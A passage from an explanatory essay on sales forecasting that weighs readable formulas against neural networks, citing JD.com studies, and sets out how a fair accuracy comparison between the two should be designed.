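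Knowledge of the business can matter more to accuracy than the kind of function. In the tests of the W-R algorithm, the plain sum of components beat all three neural networks on JD.com's sales, especially during the large shopping festival in June, but lost to all three on electricity use. For sales, specialists had chosen components that matched the main causes of demand, while the electricity forecasts used only a general-purpose trend and season. The sales method was not fully readable, however, because boosted trees helped to calculate its components.

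Simple formulas tend to be less accurate than complex models when many features interact, or when the best evidence about one product comes from other products and regions. For products that sell only occasionally, TimeHF 2.0 improved regional forecasts by 28.66 percent over the original system, compared with 12.64 percent for TimeHF 1.0. Han and colleagues attribute much of this improvement to information from other regions. A regression could include this information, but with hundreds of distribution centres the formula would be too long to read.

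### A fair comparison

To measure how much accuracy a particular retailer would lose by using a readable method, researchers would need to give every method the same information. If the network can use prices, promotions and sales in other regions, so should the regression. Testing the network on past sales alone would also show how much of its advantage comes from the other inputs.

Researchers would also need to put equal effort into each method. It would be unfair to compare a network tuned automatically fifty times with a single regression run on default settings. Readable models often improve when an analyst examines the coefficients, notices an error and adds a better feature, so matching the number of attempts would not be enough. Researchers could assign a separate team to each method and give every team the same number of working days and the same computing budget. Otherwise, the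 comparison would leave out the main advantage that Rudin claims for readable models.

The researchers should decide in advance what counts as readable, for example a formula with at most fifteen named terms that managers can use correctly in a test. Otherwise a team could keep adding terms until its formula matched the network and still call it readable. They should compare the network with several kinds of readable model and with obvious rules, such as using the spot price as the forecast.

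Every team should register its forecasts before the sales happen. This prevents leakage and stops researchers from choosing settings that happen to work well on the test data, which Sun and colleagues did when they reported the best of five values of α. The trial should last at least a year, to cover each season and the main promotions, and include enough products to distinguish a real difference from chance.

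The result would probably vary between products, so a single average could mislead. A retailer might find that a formula is as accurate as the network for milk and bread but 20 percent worse for fashion. It could then use the formula for groceries and decide whether better fashion forecasts are worth the loss of readability. They may well be worth it at JD.com's scale, since Qi and colleagues estimate that a 10 percent relative gain in accuracy saves the company tens of millions of yuan a year. A small shop might save less than it would spend on running and checking the network.
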